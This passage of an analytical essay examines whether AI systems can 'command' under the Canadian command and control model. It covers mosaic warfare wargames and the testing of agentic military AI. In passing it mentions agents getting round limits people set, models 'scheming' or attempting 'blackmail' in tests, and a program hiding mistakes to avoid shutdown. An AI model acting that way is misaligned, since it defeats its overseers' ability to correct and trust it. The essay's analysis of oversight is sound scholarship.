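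The definition of C2 does not contain the word "human", so its wording alone doesn't exclude software. Pigeau and McCann's explanation does exclude it, because they describe common intent as the overlap between a commander's intent and the intents of subordinates, each "an independent human with a creative will". On their account, a program can still help people share intent, for instance by flagging that two companies have understood an order differently. It can also contribute to coordinated action without sharing intent, as a railway signal does, provided somebody has foreseen the situations in which it will be used.

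That arrangement has limits. If the convoy program lost its link to headquarters, it would continue with its last instructions and whatever its makers and users had already given it, which takes the place of Stewart's reserve of implicit intent. The program might stop the convoys when fighting reached the road if it had a good approximation of what the colonel wants. If it had only the order to keep them moving, it would do so until someone at the roadside intervened.

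## The claim that only humans command

A program that routes relief convoys may serve a colonel's intent well, but in the Canadian model it can't command. Pigeau and McCann give three reasons for their assumption that only humans do. Only people think flexibly enough to solve complicated and unexpected operational problems. Only people accept the responsibility that goes with military success or failure. And only people have the drive to turn a satisfactory performance into an outstanding one. They assert these reasons without evidence. Combined with the rest of the model, the reasons make this argument:

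1. Command requires creativity, will and the acceptance of responsibility.
2. Only humans have creativity, will and the capacity to accept responsibility.
3. Therefore only humans command.

The conclusion follows, and a weaker premise would be enough, because a machine that lacked even one of the three qualities could not command. An inventive machine therefore does not refute the argument by itself. A critic has to show either that some machine has all three qualities or that command does not require the ones machines lack.

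The claim also weakens in the course of the 2002 article. After presenting their definitions, Pigeau and McCann say that only humans have the necessary "degree" of purposefulness and inventiveness. This wording leaves open the possibility that machines have some of each, and that a later machine might have enough.

### True by definition, or true so far

The definition of command contains the word "human", so on one reading no machine can command, whatever it does. In the same way, a car cannot win the Olympic hundred metres, however fast it is, because the rules admit only humans. On this reading, the claim that only humans command follows from the definition alone, so no experiment could refute it and the premises about creativity, will and responsibility are unnecessary.

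The claim that only humans command is true by the Canadian definition, so it is not evidence about what machines can do. McClure (2000), in *Technology and Command*, imagined a "machine commander" that would make and carry out decisions instead of assisting a person who did. McClure, an American air force officer, expected battle to become too fast for the human cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers call the OODA loop. He held that commanders are unique because they have the ability and authority to make and execute decisions, and a military could give that authority to a program. Under the Canadian definition, this would not be command, but the program would still be directing the units.

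There may be good reasons to reserve the word "command" for people. For example, a military might want to prevent its officers from ever saying that the system was in command. But that reason is about responsibility, and it needs a separate defence.

On the other reading, the claim is empirical. So far, only humans have the qualities that command requires, but this could change. The three reasons in the 2002 article make most sense this way, because they describe what people and machines are like. In *Artificial Intelligence*, LeBlanc, a Canadian officer at the staff college in 2001, also understood the claim as empirical. He cited their 1995 paper for the assumption that artificial intelligence would not develop far enough for a non-human system to exercise command. LeBlanc thought it would, and that only the timing was uncertain.

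His evidence was thin. He described a program that had learned to play checkers at a near-expert level by playing against itself, and a neural computer that could assemble an image of a blue banana with red spots. He also recalled a reason to be wary of such forecasts. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had predicted in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. By 1982 Minsky was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever attempted.

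Later writers disagree about the empirical question too. *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI* summarises an argument that AI can't safely or reliably complement human judgement of the strategic environment, let alone replace it. SCSP's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024) says it is not far-fetched that AI will become integral to military C2. In *Artificial Intelligence for Real Military Advantage* (2021), Jordan, another Canadian officer, goes further and says that humans are becoming the weak link in military decision-making. He blames some of the resistance to this idea on "carbon chauvinism". His example of human error is Flight PS752, the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in 2020. The Iranian report, which he treats with caution, said that the flight path had looked too much like that of an expected missile. The case doesn't show that a machine would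 have avoided the mistake.

The definition reserves the word "command" for humans, but it doesn't rule out a machine directing an enemy's drones. An intelligence officer could easily make the mistake of concluding that a person must be directing them because only humans command. An officer who expects invention and resolve from human adversaries needs to expect them from a machine too, if machines can show them.

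Day argues instead that the enemy's future actions will always be partly unknown, and that this will always require human will and decision-making. Uncertainty explains why a decision is necessary, since no procedure covers every case, but it does not explain why a human has to make it.

### Creativity and open mathematical problems

Mathematics is a good place to apply MacKinnon's criteria of originality, adaptiveness and realization to machines, because mathematicians can check whether an answer is right.

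*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, a 2026 philosophy preprint, lists several recent results by AI systems. A version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved a conjecture, to which the computer scientist Donald Knuth reacted with "Shock!", and an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjectures are a better test than the olympiad problems, because the people who set those problems already knew the answers.

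Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Choosing a different distance within the grid as the unit gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. Disproving this requires showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs.

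The disproof is original, since the question had been open. It is much more original than the peacekeepers' use of their rucksacks in Bosnia. It is adaptive because it solves a problem. It also seems to be realized, since it is a complete argument that mathematicians can verify.

Help from others does not normally cancel creativity. The lieutenant on the ceasefire line needed soldiers for the doorways and had a mission from headquarters. The same reasoning applies to the model, although a defender of the premise might object that people built it, gave it the problem and recognised which output was correct. According to the preprint, the disproof probably took several runs.

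By MacKinnon's test, then, the general claim that only humans are creative does not hold. Pigeau and McCann need only a narrower claim about operational problems, and mathematics is weaker evidence against that. A conjecture does not change while somebody works on it, and no adversary is trying to make the proof fail. The model was also given its problem, whereas the lieutenant had to see that the rules no longer fitted the mission.

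Plans are closer to the operational case. Software that writes a good course of action takes over at least one of the planning steps that Pigeau and McCann reserve for people. But it is hard to establish that a plan is good, because nobody can check it the way they would check a proof. An article in Military Strategy Magazine warns that language-based, probabilistic systems present the appearance of intelligence. In mathematics that appearance doesn't matter much, because a false step invalidates the proof. But readers of a well-written plan may not notice that it sends tanks over a bridge that can't bear them.

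Games provide most of the older evidence. Jordan points to programs that beat people at chess, Go and video games. He compares military decisions to tasks that require long-term planning and quick choices among millions of possible actions, with imperfect knowledge. But a game has fixed rules and a score, and a program can play it millions of times. McClure suggested that military simulations could provide part of the logic behind a machine commander's decisions. A program could practise on them, but a simulation is itself control and contains its designers' assumptions. A plan that wins in a simulation may depend on a feature that the real ground does not have.

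Researchers could test the premise by giving a staff and a program the same mission and asking experienced officers to rate the plans for novelty and feasibility without knowing which plan came from the program. They would then play the plans out against a human opponent who is free to do anything. This would test originality and adaptiveness, but not realization, which requires people to carry the plan out. If a commander adopts a program's plan and sees it through, the idea came from the program and the determination from the commander. MacKinnon's criteria don't require both to come from the same source, so the operation could be creative even though neither the program nor the commander met all three criteria alone.

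Pigeau and McCann note that later researchers stressed that creative behaviour involves intention and personal identity, but do not add these to their own criteria. Adding them would help their case, because a machine could then meet the creativity premise only by having a will, and the mathematical results would no longer count against the premise.

### The reply that productivity is not creativity

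*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* defends a richer notion of creativity, which goes back to Descartes. He argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words, even in response to things acting on it, but could never arrange them in varied ways to reply appropriately to whatever people said. In this observation, the preprint separates productivity, the ability to combine given elements by rules into new structures, from creativity, the ability to use productivity in ways that suit the situation without being determined by any identifiable stimulus.

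According to this argument, language models have productivity, and their makers keep improving it. But a model produces nothing until it receives an input, and then it always produces something unless its makers have programmed it otherwise. Its answers are appropriate because people have shaped them to match human judgement. This also applies to the unit distance disproof, where the model responded to its input as it does to any other request. The preprint takes up Noam Chomsky's summary of Descartes, that a machine can be impelled to act but not inclined, while people can often be inclined but not impelled.

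According to the reply, nothing in the situation at the ceasefire line made the lieutenant think of the doorways. Another lieutenant with the same orders might have waited. A program asked for options has to return some, however clever they are.

This distinction is coherent, but it doesn't support the creativity premise as Pigeau and McCann stated it, because MacKinnon's criteria concern what a process achieves and don't mention freedom from stimuli. Under the richer notion, the quality of an output has no bearing on whether it is creative. No mathematical result could then refute the premise, but the premise would also predict nothing about the quality of a machine's plans. Pigeau and McCann wanted creativity because command must solve problems that nobody has seen before, and a military could do very well at that with productivity alone. The preprint accepts that a productive machine can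 be extremely useful because it behaves mechanically.

The contrast with people is also less secure than it looks. Command usually responds to something, such as an order, an attack or the loss of a sergeant. The preprint claims that such events don't determine what a person does. But language models also give varying answers to the same request. The preprint rightly answers that randomness isn't freedom, though much of the contrast then rests on the belief that human behaviour has no sufficient causes. The preprint supports this belief by pointing out that nobody has identified such causes, and it allows that science might still explain ordinary language use. If science does, people and machines might differ only in how complicated the causes of their behaviour are.

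### Whether an AI agent reaches its own decision

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes many steps towards a goal and acts through other software. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gathers information about a programming task, acts, checks the result and continues, and it can try another repair if one fails. In incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, agents got round limits that people had set for them.

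Will requires determination as well as a decision of one's own, and agents seem to have something like determination. Persistence alone is weak evidence of it, since a thermostat keeps heating a room with the window open, but an agent can also change its method when the old one fails. Unlike a commander, an agent does not have to overcome fatigue or fear. This need not disqualify it, because Pigeau and McCann define determination by the opposition it meets and not by how hard the effort feels.

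Whether an agent reaches its own decision is harder to say. The preprint argues that it doesn't, because its actions always trace back to something outside it. One catalogue describes eighteen designs for agents, and in every one the agent serves identifiable human goals. Even the design called a "proactive goal creator" tries to anticipate what its user wants. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, people registered the agents and directed them to post, and the platform prompted them at intervals to take part. The agents had looked like a counterexample because they wrote more than 120,000 posts within days, some about forming unions and about a new religion called Crustafarianism.

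If the argument rests only on where the goal came from, it also implies that a captain under mission command does not command. The captain receives a goal from above, and the army prompts the captain to act in many ways. The captain's own contribution is to decide how to reach the goal, and an agent that works for hours on a broad instruction does this too.

The preprint also has an answer for agents that act against their instructions, such as models that some researchers describe as "scheming" or attempting "blackmail" in tests. It regards such a model as malfunctioning, and its behaviour as a function of the test environment. But this makes "environment" broad enough to cover anything an agent does. Chomsky made the same objection to B. F. Skinner's theory of language, and the preprint relies on his objection. Skinner could name the stimulus for a remark only after hearing the remark.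 Similarly, an observer can predict that an agent will respond to a prompt, but may be able to say only afterwards which part of the environment led it to break a particular rule.

A better distinction is how people and programs take on an assigned goal. People can make the goal their own or hold back their commitment, as car workers do when they work to rule. Language models do refuse some requests, because their makers trained them to. Soldiers' values also come partly from training, but an army has to win its soldiers over and can fail, whereas a program's makers can change its goals without persuading it.

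Pigeau and McCann do not say how much of a decision has to be one's own. If choosing the method is enough, some agents already meet that half of their definition of will. If one must also adopt the aim, the preprint's examples give no good reason to think that agents do so. The second standard better fits Pigeau and McCann's example of working to rule, because the workers withdraw their commitment to the company's aim.

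### Answering for an act, or being switched off

Responsibility appears in the original assumption and in the CAR model, but not in the definition of command. Pigeau and McCann use it in their rifle example. They also call intrinsic responsibility, the obligation a person feels towards the mission, the driving force behind creativity. On that view, intrinsic responsibility enters the definition indirectly, as part of will. Extrinsic responsibility, the willingness to be held accountable, does not enter it in this way.

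If a program in charge of an air defence battery shoots down an airliner, investigators can read its records, and the military can switch it off, retrain it or take away its authority to fire. These steps may prevent another disaster, but engineers would do much the same with a faulty missile. An officer who had given the order would also have to explain it, and could accept the blame or try to escape it. Extrinsic responsibility is about how the officer responds to being held to account.

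A program could easily produce the sentence "I accept responsibility", but that would be no better evidence of responsibility than the careless captain's signature for the ammunition depot. An agent's conduct would be better evidence, for example if it reported its own errors without prompting, even when the report led its operators to shut it down. A program that did this reliably would serve superiors better than an officer who hides losses, and it would serve part of the purpose of extrinsic responsibility.

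It would still be odd to call the program willing to answer. Courts martial affect officers because officers care about their freedom, rank and reputation. Switching off a program doesn't punish it unless it has something of its own to lose. If it did care about staying in operation, punishment might work, but the program would also have a motive to hide its mistakes. Identity is also a problem. The captain who signed for the depot is the same person when the shells go missing, but by the time of an inquiry, a program's makers may have replaced it, or there may be a thousand copies, only one of which fired.

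In another note, Pigeau and McCann refer readers to research that treats responsibility as a matter of social judgement. But extrinsic responsibility, as they define it, depends on acceptance, so a society could not give it to machines by agreeing to, as it could if responsibility were only a matter of attribution. Their premise that machines cannot accept responsibility is plausible for present ones, and better supported than the claims about creativity and will.

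Even so, it doesn't show that only humans command, because dangerous command is still command. If Eichmann could command, accepting responsibility can't be a condition for commanding at all. Pigeau and McCann even describe the dangerous quadrant as a possible result of "automating command capability", which seems to allow that the capability can be automated. They could reply that the system only carries out control, though it holds authority that a commander should have. But then the quadrant would contain both bad commanders and things that aren't commanders, and the model would need a way to tell them apart.

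The responsibility premise therefore supports a different conclusion, that militaries should not let machines command. This conclusion is about what is safe and right, and it would hold even if a machine were as inventive and determined as any general.

### Putting "agent" in place of "human"

The definition of command could be changed to read "the creative expression of an agent's will necessary to accomplish the mission", where an agent is anything that can have a will, human or not. Whether any machine qualified would then be a question of fact.

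The definition of control would keep its wording, because it refers only to command, but it would cover more. If a program with a will invented a new reporting procedure, the procedure would be control in its own right. Under the original definition, it is control only because people made the program and so invented the procedure indirectly, or because a person adopted it.

If the definition did not limit command to humans, the distinction between commanding and controlling would change little. Relaying an order unchanged would still be controlling, whether a person or a machine did it, and changing a plan to suit an unforeseen situation would still be commanding. An unmanned aircraft that had a will and found another approach to its target would be commanding, just as the lone fighter pilot is. The awkward cases would also remain. An aircraft that abandoned its target for one it preferred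 would raise the same question about "the mission" as the sergeant who leads a mutiny.

The claim that everyone can command would need restating, because it rests on a view about what all humans can do. No similar view holds for agents in general, so someone would have to find out what each kind of machine can do.

The CAR model would need more repair. A government could assign legal authority to a program, and the program could gain something like personal authority if the staff came to trust it. Competency fits less well. A program has no fear to master, and it is unclear whether it should therefore get the highest score for emotional competency or no score at all. The Balanced Command Envelope, the region where the three dimensions match, would also lead to strange advice. On the invented scale from 0 to 10 used earlier, a program with high competency, high authority and no acceptance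 of responsibility might stand at (9, 8, 0), far inside dangerous command. Cutting its authority to 1 gives (9, 1, 0), still far outside the envelope. A person in that position would be bored and might resign, but a program doesn't get bored. For machines, then, the model's advice that authority should not exceed responsibility makes sense, but competency may exceed both.

The largest change would be to the consequences of ranking command above control. Pigeau and McCann rank command higher because it creates control and changes it to suit the situation. Because their definition says "human", this ranking puts people above machines. If the definition said "agent" instead, the ranking would no longer do so, and anyone who wants people above machines would have to argue for it from responsibility or on other grounds.

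A colonel might receive orders from a planning program all day and forward them unchanged, while the program revises them as the fighting develops. Under the new wording, if the program has a will, it is commanding and the colonel is controlling. Under the original wording, the colonel is still controlling, but the program can't command because it isn't human, so nobody has commanded since someone decided to start the program, even though units are moving and fighting.

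## Whether machine-run processes still count as control

A planning program can't command in the Canadian model, but that doesn't settle whether it is control. The model describes control as something command devises to enable itself and to manage risk, and software that runs a process by itself may not fit that description.

Four systems show where the definition fits machine-run control well and where it doesn't: a thermostat, an air defence system in automatic mode, software that generates and ranks courses of action, and an AI agent that gathers information and revises a plan. Each leaves a person less to do than the one before. A system is control if command devised it to enable command and to manage risk. How well it does so determines only whether it is good control. Pigeau and McCann's table of commanding and controlling acts is a further check, since a process that is only control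 should perform only controlling acts.

### A thermostat and an air defence battery

If an officer has a thermostat installed in the computer room of a field headquarters and sets it to 20 degrees, command has devised it, at least by choosing it. The thermostat enables command because the staff need the computers, and it manages the risk that heat will shut them down. It also monitors the temperature and carries out a fixed procedure, both of which are controlling acts.

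Pigeau and McCann count starting and stopping control as commanding. The thermostat doesn't command in this sense, because it starts and stops only the cooler. The control process continues whether the cooler is on or off, until a person changes the setting or pulls the plug, and that person is commanding, if only slightly.

In automatic mode, an air defence system's software tracks objects in the air, compares each one's speed, height, heading and identification signal with set criteria, and, without waiting for the crew, fires at those that match. People wrote the criteria and an officer turned the mode on, so command devised the process. The process enables command because no crew could deal with a dozen incoming missiles by hand. It reduces the risk that a missile gets through but adds the risk of shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft.

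In the rifle example, the shooter who decides on the first shot is commanding, because he or she judges the conditions and accepts responsibility. When the battery fires, the software judges the conditions by comparing numbers, and nobody accepts responsibility at that moment. Going by the rifle example alone, the software has taken over an act of command. According to the table, however, people did the commanding beforehand, because establishing the conditions for starting an action counts as commanding. The variant with two people supports the table. In that variant, whoever says when to shoot is commanding, and the officer who turned on automatic mode has in effect said when to shoot for every object that meets the criteria.

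But the officer gave that instruction for a class of targets without seeing any of them. Suppose the officer expects a raid and turns the mode on at 2:00 a.m., and at 3:40 a damaged friendly aircraft returns with a dead identification signal. Nobody has judged the conditions since 2:00. This is still control, because rules of engagement also settle cases in advance, but a soldier applying those rules might notice that the aircraft is trailing smoke. The officer's act of command was to judge that the criteria would suit whatever flew past until somebody turned the mode off, and that judgement has to cover more situations the longer the mode stays on.

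### Software that writes the plan

In the Canadian model, military plans are "formal processes for conducting an operation", so anyone who writes a plan creates a new process. Pigeau and McCann's table lists creating new structures and processes as commanding, and their text gives plans as an example. A program that turns a commander's tasks into three courses of action and ranks them is therefore doing what the table classes as commanding.

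A defender of the model could reply that the program produces only candidate plans, and that a plan becomes a military process when a commander adopts it. This reply works as long as the commander weighs the candidates. A commander who approves the top one without reading it adds nothing to it, like the platoon commander who relays an order word for word.

Another reply is that the program creates nothing new. It carries out an existing process, the planning procedure its programmers wrote, and the plan results from that procedure as a range correction results from a gunnery drill. This is convincing for a simple program. But a staff captain who works through the planning manual also follows a procedure somebody else wrote, and Pigeau and McCann treat devising the candidate plans as a person's work. The same plan would then count as a product of command if the captain wrote it and of control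 if the program did.

They could accept this, since commanding is an expression of will and the program has none. But the table would then sort only the acts of people. Everything a machine does would go in the controlling column by default, so nobody could use the table to find out whether software had taken over part of a commander's work.

### Mosaic warfare

Mosaic warfare is a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that would rely on such software throughout a force. It would replace some large, multipurpose units with many small ones that each do one or two things, and software would combine and recombine them during the fighting. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study that DARPA sponsored at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington, gives the example of replacing three destroyers with a frigate and several unmanned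 vessels. A drone might switch between being a sensor, a decoy and a radio relay during an operation. The aim is to give the enemy more problems at once than it can solve.

A human staff could not keep track of so many combinations, so Clark and colleagues propose what they call human command and machine control. The commander plans an approach that reflects superiors' intent, assigns tasks through a computer interface, and enters estimates of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The control system finds the units within communication and keeps their number manageable, and the commander chooses which to make available. The system then collects bids on each task, which depend on factors such as a unit's distance, speed, condition, and likelihood of success. It uses the bids to assemble a course of action and returns it to the commander.

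The machines that Clark and colleagues describe do more than the controlling column allows, although the division of labour resembles the Canadian model, with flexibility and creative insight assigned to humans and speed and scale to machines. Clark and colleagues criticise earlier American concepts for trying to build a communications network to support a chosen command structure. In mosaic warfare, the command structure follows the communications, and commanders control whatever forces they can reach. If losing a relay drone cuts a vessel off from one commander but not another, the software may reassign the vessel to the second. In Canadian terms, the chain of command is a control structure, and changing a structure because the situation demands it is commanding. Designers who wrote the reassignment rule in advance could say that the software was only adjusting the structure according to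 an existing plan, and they would be right if they foresaw this kind of reassignment.

Creativity is also less clearly divided between people and software than the phrase "human command" suggests. Clark and colleagues worry that junior officers who are cut off from headquarters have no planning staff, and may fall back on habitual tactics that the enemy can predict. Software that offers them options would enable command by giving them an opportunity they lacked. The officer would supply the purpose and choose among the options, but much of the originality would come from the software, which would propose the unexpected combinations of units meant to confuse the enemy. Clark and colleagues also expect this division to change, with commanders scrutinising the recommendations at first and perhaps accepting them more readily as the software built up a good record.

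CSBA ran three wargames that compared mosaic forces with traditional ones in future conflicts. They tested five hypotheses:

- Commanders can come to trust machine control.
- Mosaic forces look more complex to the enemy and degrade its decisions.
- Mosaic forces can take more actions at the same time.
- They decide faster.
- Commanders can carry out their strategy better with them.

Clark and colleagues report evidence for many of the expected benefits, but with serious caveats. They had to make assumptions about logistics, communications and AI, and they greatly simplified the units' characteristics. Players also tended to accept the proposed courses of action "without significant question or analysis".

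The software in these games was a stand-in. *Mosaic wargame series* (OR/MS Today, 2019), which the same three researchers wrote while the project was still under way, describes their "Mosaic Controller" as a heuristic, "not a true AI". Players entered a few high-level preferences, such as their priorities, their tolerance for risk and the mix of manned and unmanned units they wanted. The program then returned a menu of courses of action that assigned forces to several battles, with an overall score. The builders at first required every force to be sufficient for its task, but they quickly dropped that requirement. The version they used always returned a feasible assignment, however poor. It could indicate that a task was beyond the force only through a low score, whereas a human staff can tell the commander directly.

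The players did influence the menu, because the controller used their own estimate of the enemy's strength to predict each battle. It made the prediction with Lanchester's equations, which calculate how two forces wear each other down. In the simplest version for aimed fire, each side loses people or vehicles in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. If 100 vehicles fight 80 of equal quality to the end, √(100² − 80²) = 60 of the larger force survive. A commander with 100 vehicles who entered 80 for the enemy when the true figure was 110 would therefore be shown a victory but lose the battle in the game.

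Sliders also let the players set how much each battle counted towards the score. Suppose, with invented numbers and a simple weighted average, that plan A scores 0.9 at a port and 0.3 at a bridge, while plan B scores 0.6 and 0.7. Plan A ranks first if the port has more than about 57 percent of the weight, and plan B if it has less. A player who moves the slider past that point decides which plan ranks first. In Canadian terms, that player is commanding by setting conditions, even if he or she then accepts the top plan unread. However, the sliders can only change the ranking of plans the program has generated.

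The builders made contingency plans in case the teams revolted, but the players accepted the recommendations readily, and some credited the controller with features that its builders knew it didn't have. This only weakly supports the hypothesis about trust, because it shows that commanders can come to trust such a program, but not that the program deserves it. The rules also rewarded quick acceptance, because teams lost effectiveness for the time they took to choose. The penalty was as much as 40 percent in some cases, and a few times it made a larger and better force lose.

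DARPA ran a separate series of games with Marine Corps University and the US Army Reserve's 75th Innovation Command, and the initial findings were also encouraging. An article in War on the Rocks concluded from those findings that the mosaic concept was "a viable way ahead". DARPA was behind both series, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

### Rules that nobody wrote

The Mosaic Controller easily passes the test of being devised by people. Its builders chose every rule and could explain any score. A more capable successor would probably be a trained model, whose rules nobody writes. Its makers start with a program with a very large number of adjustable values, run it on examples, measure how far its answers are from the ones they want, and change the values slightly to reduce the gap. After many repetitions, the program may reliably send a scouting drone ahead of a missile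 boat, though no line of code contains that rule and the engineers may not know the program has learned it.

Engineers who train a model choose the examples, the measure of success and when to stop. Pigeau and McCann allow that people can invent control "indirectly", and this is a clear case. But armies also shape their soldiers through training, and choose the exercises and the standard for passing. Pigeau and McCann list soldiers, battle groups and squadrons as examples of military structures, so a well-drilled platoon is control too. Yet they also hold that any soldier can command. Counting a trained model as control therefore doesn't show that it never commands. To show that, Pigeau and McCann have to rely on their claim that only humans command.

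Command can also satisfy the phrase "devised by command" by adopting something, as with the contractor's radio. People adopting a radio can find out fairly well what they are getting, but with a trained model they depend on tests, which may be less informative than they appear.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones. Testers can't try every case, so they commonly group cases that should lead to the same kind of behaviour and sample from each group. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other takes away the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same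 group and try only the harmless one.

A commander who adopted the system after that test would have knowingly accepted how it handles maintenance units. But it would be a stretch to say that command devised the system's tendency to strip the screen from an attack. The system as a whole is still control, just as a manual with a misprint is. Unlike a misprint, which a careful reader can find, this tendency may go unnoticed until it harms an operation.

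Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that a system is reliable in one role under stated assumptions. They also discuss written constraints, such as a list of actions that need prior authorisation, which a separate program checks before the system acts. Such a checker is the older kind of control, with rules that people wrote and can read. A military can use one to check the actions of a model whose rules nobody wrote, but it blocks only the actions its programmers anticipated.

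### An agent that revises the plan

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a capability in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues cite it as a reason to settle now what tests of such agents can establish. In one of their scenarios, a planning agent receives a campaign objective and works on it over a long period. It keeps its earlier options in memory. When the enemy moves, the weather changes or new intelligence comes in, it changes its priorities and updates the options without being asked. It assigns parts of the work to separate agents for supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and combines their results.

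Pigeau and McCann illustrated the human origin of control by saying that "plans do not change of their own accord". In this scenario they do, in the sense that no person decides the particular change. The agent also performs acts from every row of the commanding column. It creates a structure when it divides the work among other agents, it starts and stops their tasks, and it modifies the plan because the situation demands it.

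Automated air defence counts as control because people provided for its actions beforehand. That argument is weaker for an agent told to keep the options current, because it could make any revision count as an adjustment under an existing plan. Suppose the objective is to stop supplies reaching an enemy-held island, and every option the staff has seen involves capturing its port. Overnight the agent drops the landing and proposes mining the sea approaches. If the instruction to keep the options current covers this change, it covers every change, and nothing the agent does to the plans could count as commanding. The 2002 article supports a narrower reading, because it describes commanding as making "unanticipated changes to plans", and nobody had anticipated the mining.

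In that example the commander can still reject the mines. Another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios has no such safeguard. A coordination system passes direction between the strategic, operational and tactical levels and adjusts priorities and resource assignments as the campaign develops, without waiting for requests. Its changes take effect immediately. So even if adoption by a commander explains why the planning agent isn't commanding, that explanation can't apply to the coordination system.

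Whether the agent enables command depends on what the commander can see of its work. Current options help, but the commander can't tell from outside whether a change of priority came from new intelligence or from a misreading of the commander's intent. The agent's effect on risk is also mixed. The supply, strike and collection agents may each return a sound answer, but the answers may rest on different assumptions about where the forces will be. Staff officers used to find such conflicts by talking to one another, and that check disappears when the agents exchange the drafts instead. Richard and colleagues say that they mostly inferred these problems from the properties of agents and of test methods, and that nobody has tested them empirically.

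CSIS's think-tank report *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* favours smaller staffs with AI support, but keeps people to verify recommendations and to take over if networks fail. Taking over is command in the fullest sense, because it means stopping one process and starting another. The people who do it will need to know how the plan has changed since they last read it.

### Who set the initial conditions

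Pigeau and McCann's best general defence is that algorithms do not set their own initial conditions. Somebody set the thermostat to 20 degrees, wrote the battery's criteria, moved the sliders and gave the agent its objective. This accurately describes how all four systems began, but it is less informative about where each system is now.

Let *s*₀ be everything a system holds when people start it, *x*ₜ the information that comes in at step *t*, and *f* the rule that turns the two into the next state:

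*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

For the thermostat, people supply *f* and the setting, and the room supplies *x*. The setting changes only when a person changes it, so the thermostat's behaviour reflects the officer's choice however long it runs. The agent's state includes its own notes and earlier plans, and it also partly determines *x*, because it chooses which sources to consult. After a hundred steps, people still set *s*₀, but *s*₁₀₀ also reflects a hundred of the agent's choices about what to read and remember.

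An agent that keeps its memory between sessions sets some of its own initial conditions, because what it wrote in one session is part of what it starts with in the next. Pigeau and McCann's remark then holds only if "initial" means the agent's very first start, which may be months back. Richard and colleagues describe a watch officer who inherits a picture of the sea from such a system and can't tell which parts are observations and which are the system's earlier inferences. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing under present practice prompts a new test.

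People can partly restore this defence by setting the conditions again. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system its testers approved, periodically running a sample of live inputs through it, and comparing the results. They also suggest that evidence for a system should expire. If an officer reviews the agent's memory and objective every morning and deletes what is wrong, the officer has set the conditions again, and the defence holds for the first part of the day. Its strength depends on how recently a person set the conditions and knew what they were.

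### Command at the start, control afterwards

Richard and colleagues offer a rival account that uses initial conditions differently. They take command to be setting intent and initial conditions, and control to be modifying those conditions as the situation evolves. They call this account neutral about who performs either function. They present it alongside the official American definition, which instead requires a properly designated commander. Their account fits better with the work of David Alberts and Richard Hayes, which they also rely on.

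Alberts and Hayes classify approaches to C2 by who decides, who interacts with whom, and who knows what. Richard and colleagues argue that agents change all three, often without anyone having decided on the change. An agent that selects its sources shares in the decision because it determines what information the commander has to reason with. An agent that distributes work comes between people who used to deal with each other directly, and its memory changes what the next shift knows. Clark and colleagues take a similar view, defining autonomy as a delegated share of decision-making rather than a property of a machine.

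On the rival account, approving a system for service is command, because it fixes the intent and the starting conditions. When the system later changes those conditions, it has taken over control. The two accounts classify the four systems like this:

| System | Canadian model | Rival account |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Control, performing only controlling acts | Control by a machine |
| Air defence in automatic mode | Control; people commanded when they wrote the criteria and turned it on | Control by a machine, within conditions that people set |
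| Software that generates and ranks plans | Control, though it performs a commanding act | Command in part, if its plan sets the starting conditions; control when it updates the plan |
| Agent that revises a plan | Control by origin, though it performs every kind of commanding act | Control by a machine, and command if it changes the intent |

The rival account classifies the four systems better. It describes the work without reference to who does it, so analysts can use it to record that work has passed from a person to a machine. Under the Canadian model, the agent either counts as control because of its origin, whatever it does, or counts as commanding, which the model rules out.

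The rival account has two problems. Plan-writing software gets one label when it drafts the first plan and another when it revises it, though it is doing the same thing. The border between intent and conditions is also unclear. Richard and colleagues count reordering priorities as control, and conclude that a system that does so acquires the right to decide by default. But a commander who ranks the port above the bridge is expressing intent, so software that reverses the ranking has changed the intent, which would be command by their own definition.

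The rival account also loses a distinction that the Canadian table preserves. It counts both correcting the range of a gun and abandoning the whole fire plan as control, because both are changes made as the situation evolves. The Canadian table separates them by whether anybody had provided for the change, a test as useful for software as for gunners. The rival account is weakest when applied to people. Private Haggard organised his attack at Dieppe after the raid had begun, so it would count as control, and only those who had planned the raid and set its starting conditions would have commanded.

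## How control acts back on commanders

The Canadian table of commanding and controlling sorts acts by whether people create, change or follow control. Control also affects the people who use it, as Pigeau and McCann knew. In 2002 they wrote that control should always be subordinate to command, but they also counted overcoming the restrictions of control among the critical functions of command. That function would hardly be necessary if control always stayed subordinate.

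### Over-control

Over-control is control that has grown until it restricts the initiative it was meant to enable. Pigeau and McCann take an example from Martin van Creveld's account of the war in Vietnam. While a company commander fought on the ground, the battalion commander circled above in a helicopter. The brigade commander watched them both from a helicopter about a thousand feet higher, and the division commander flew above him. The senior officers used their helicopters and radios to micromanage the fighting.

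A helicopter gives a commander a better view, which makes it tempting to give orders. Under the Canadian definition, control should enable command, but the definition does not specify whose command. The helicopters enabled the division commander but hindered the captain below. When a staff asks whether a new system enables command, officers of different ranks may therefore correctly give opposite answers.

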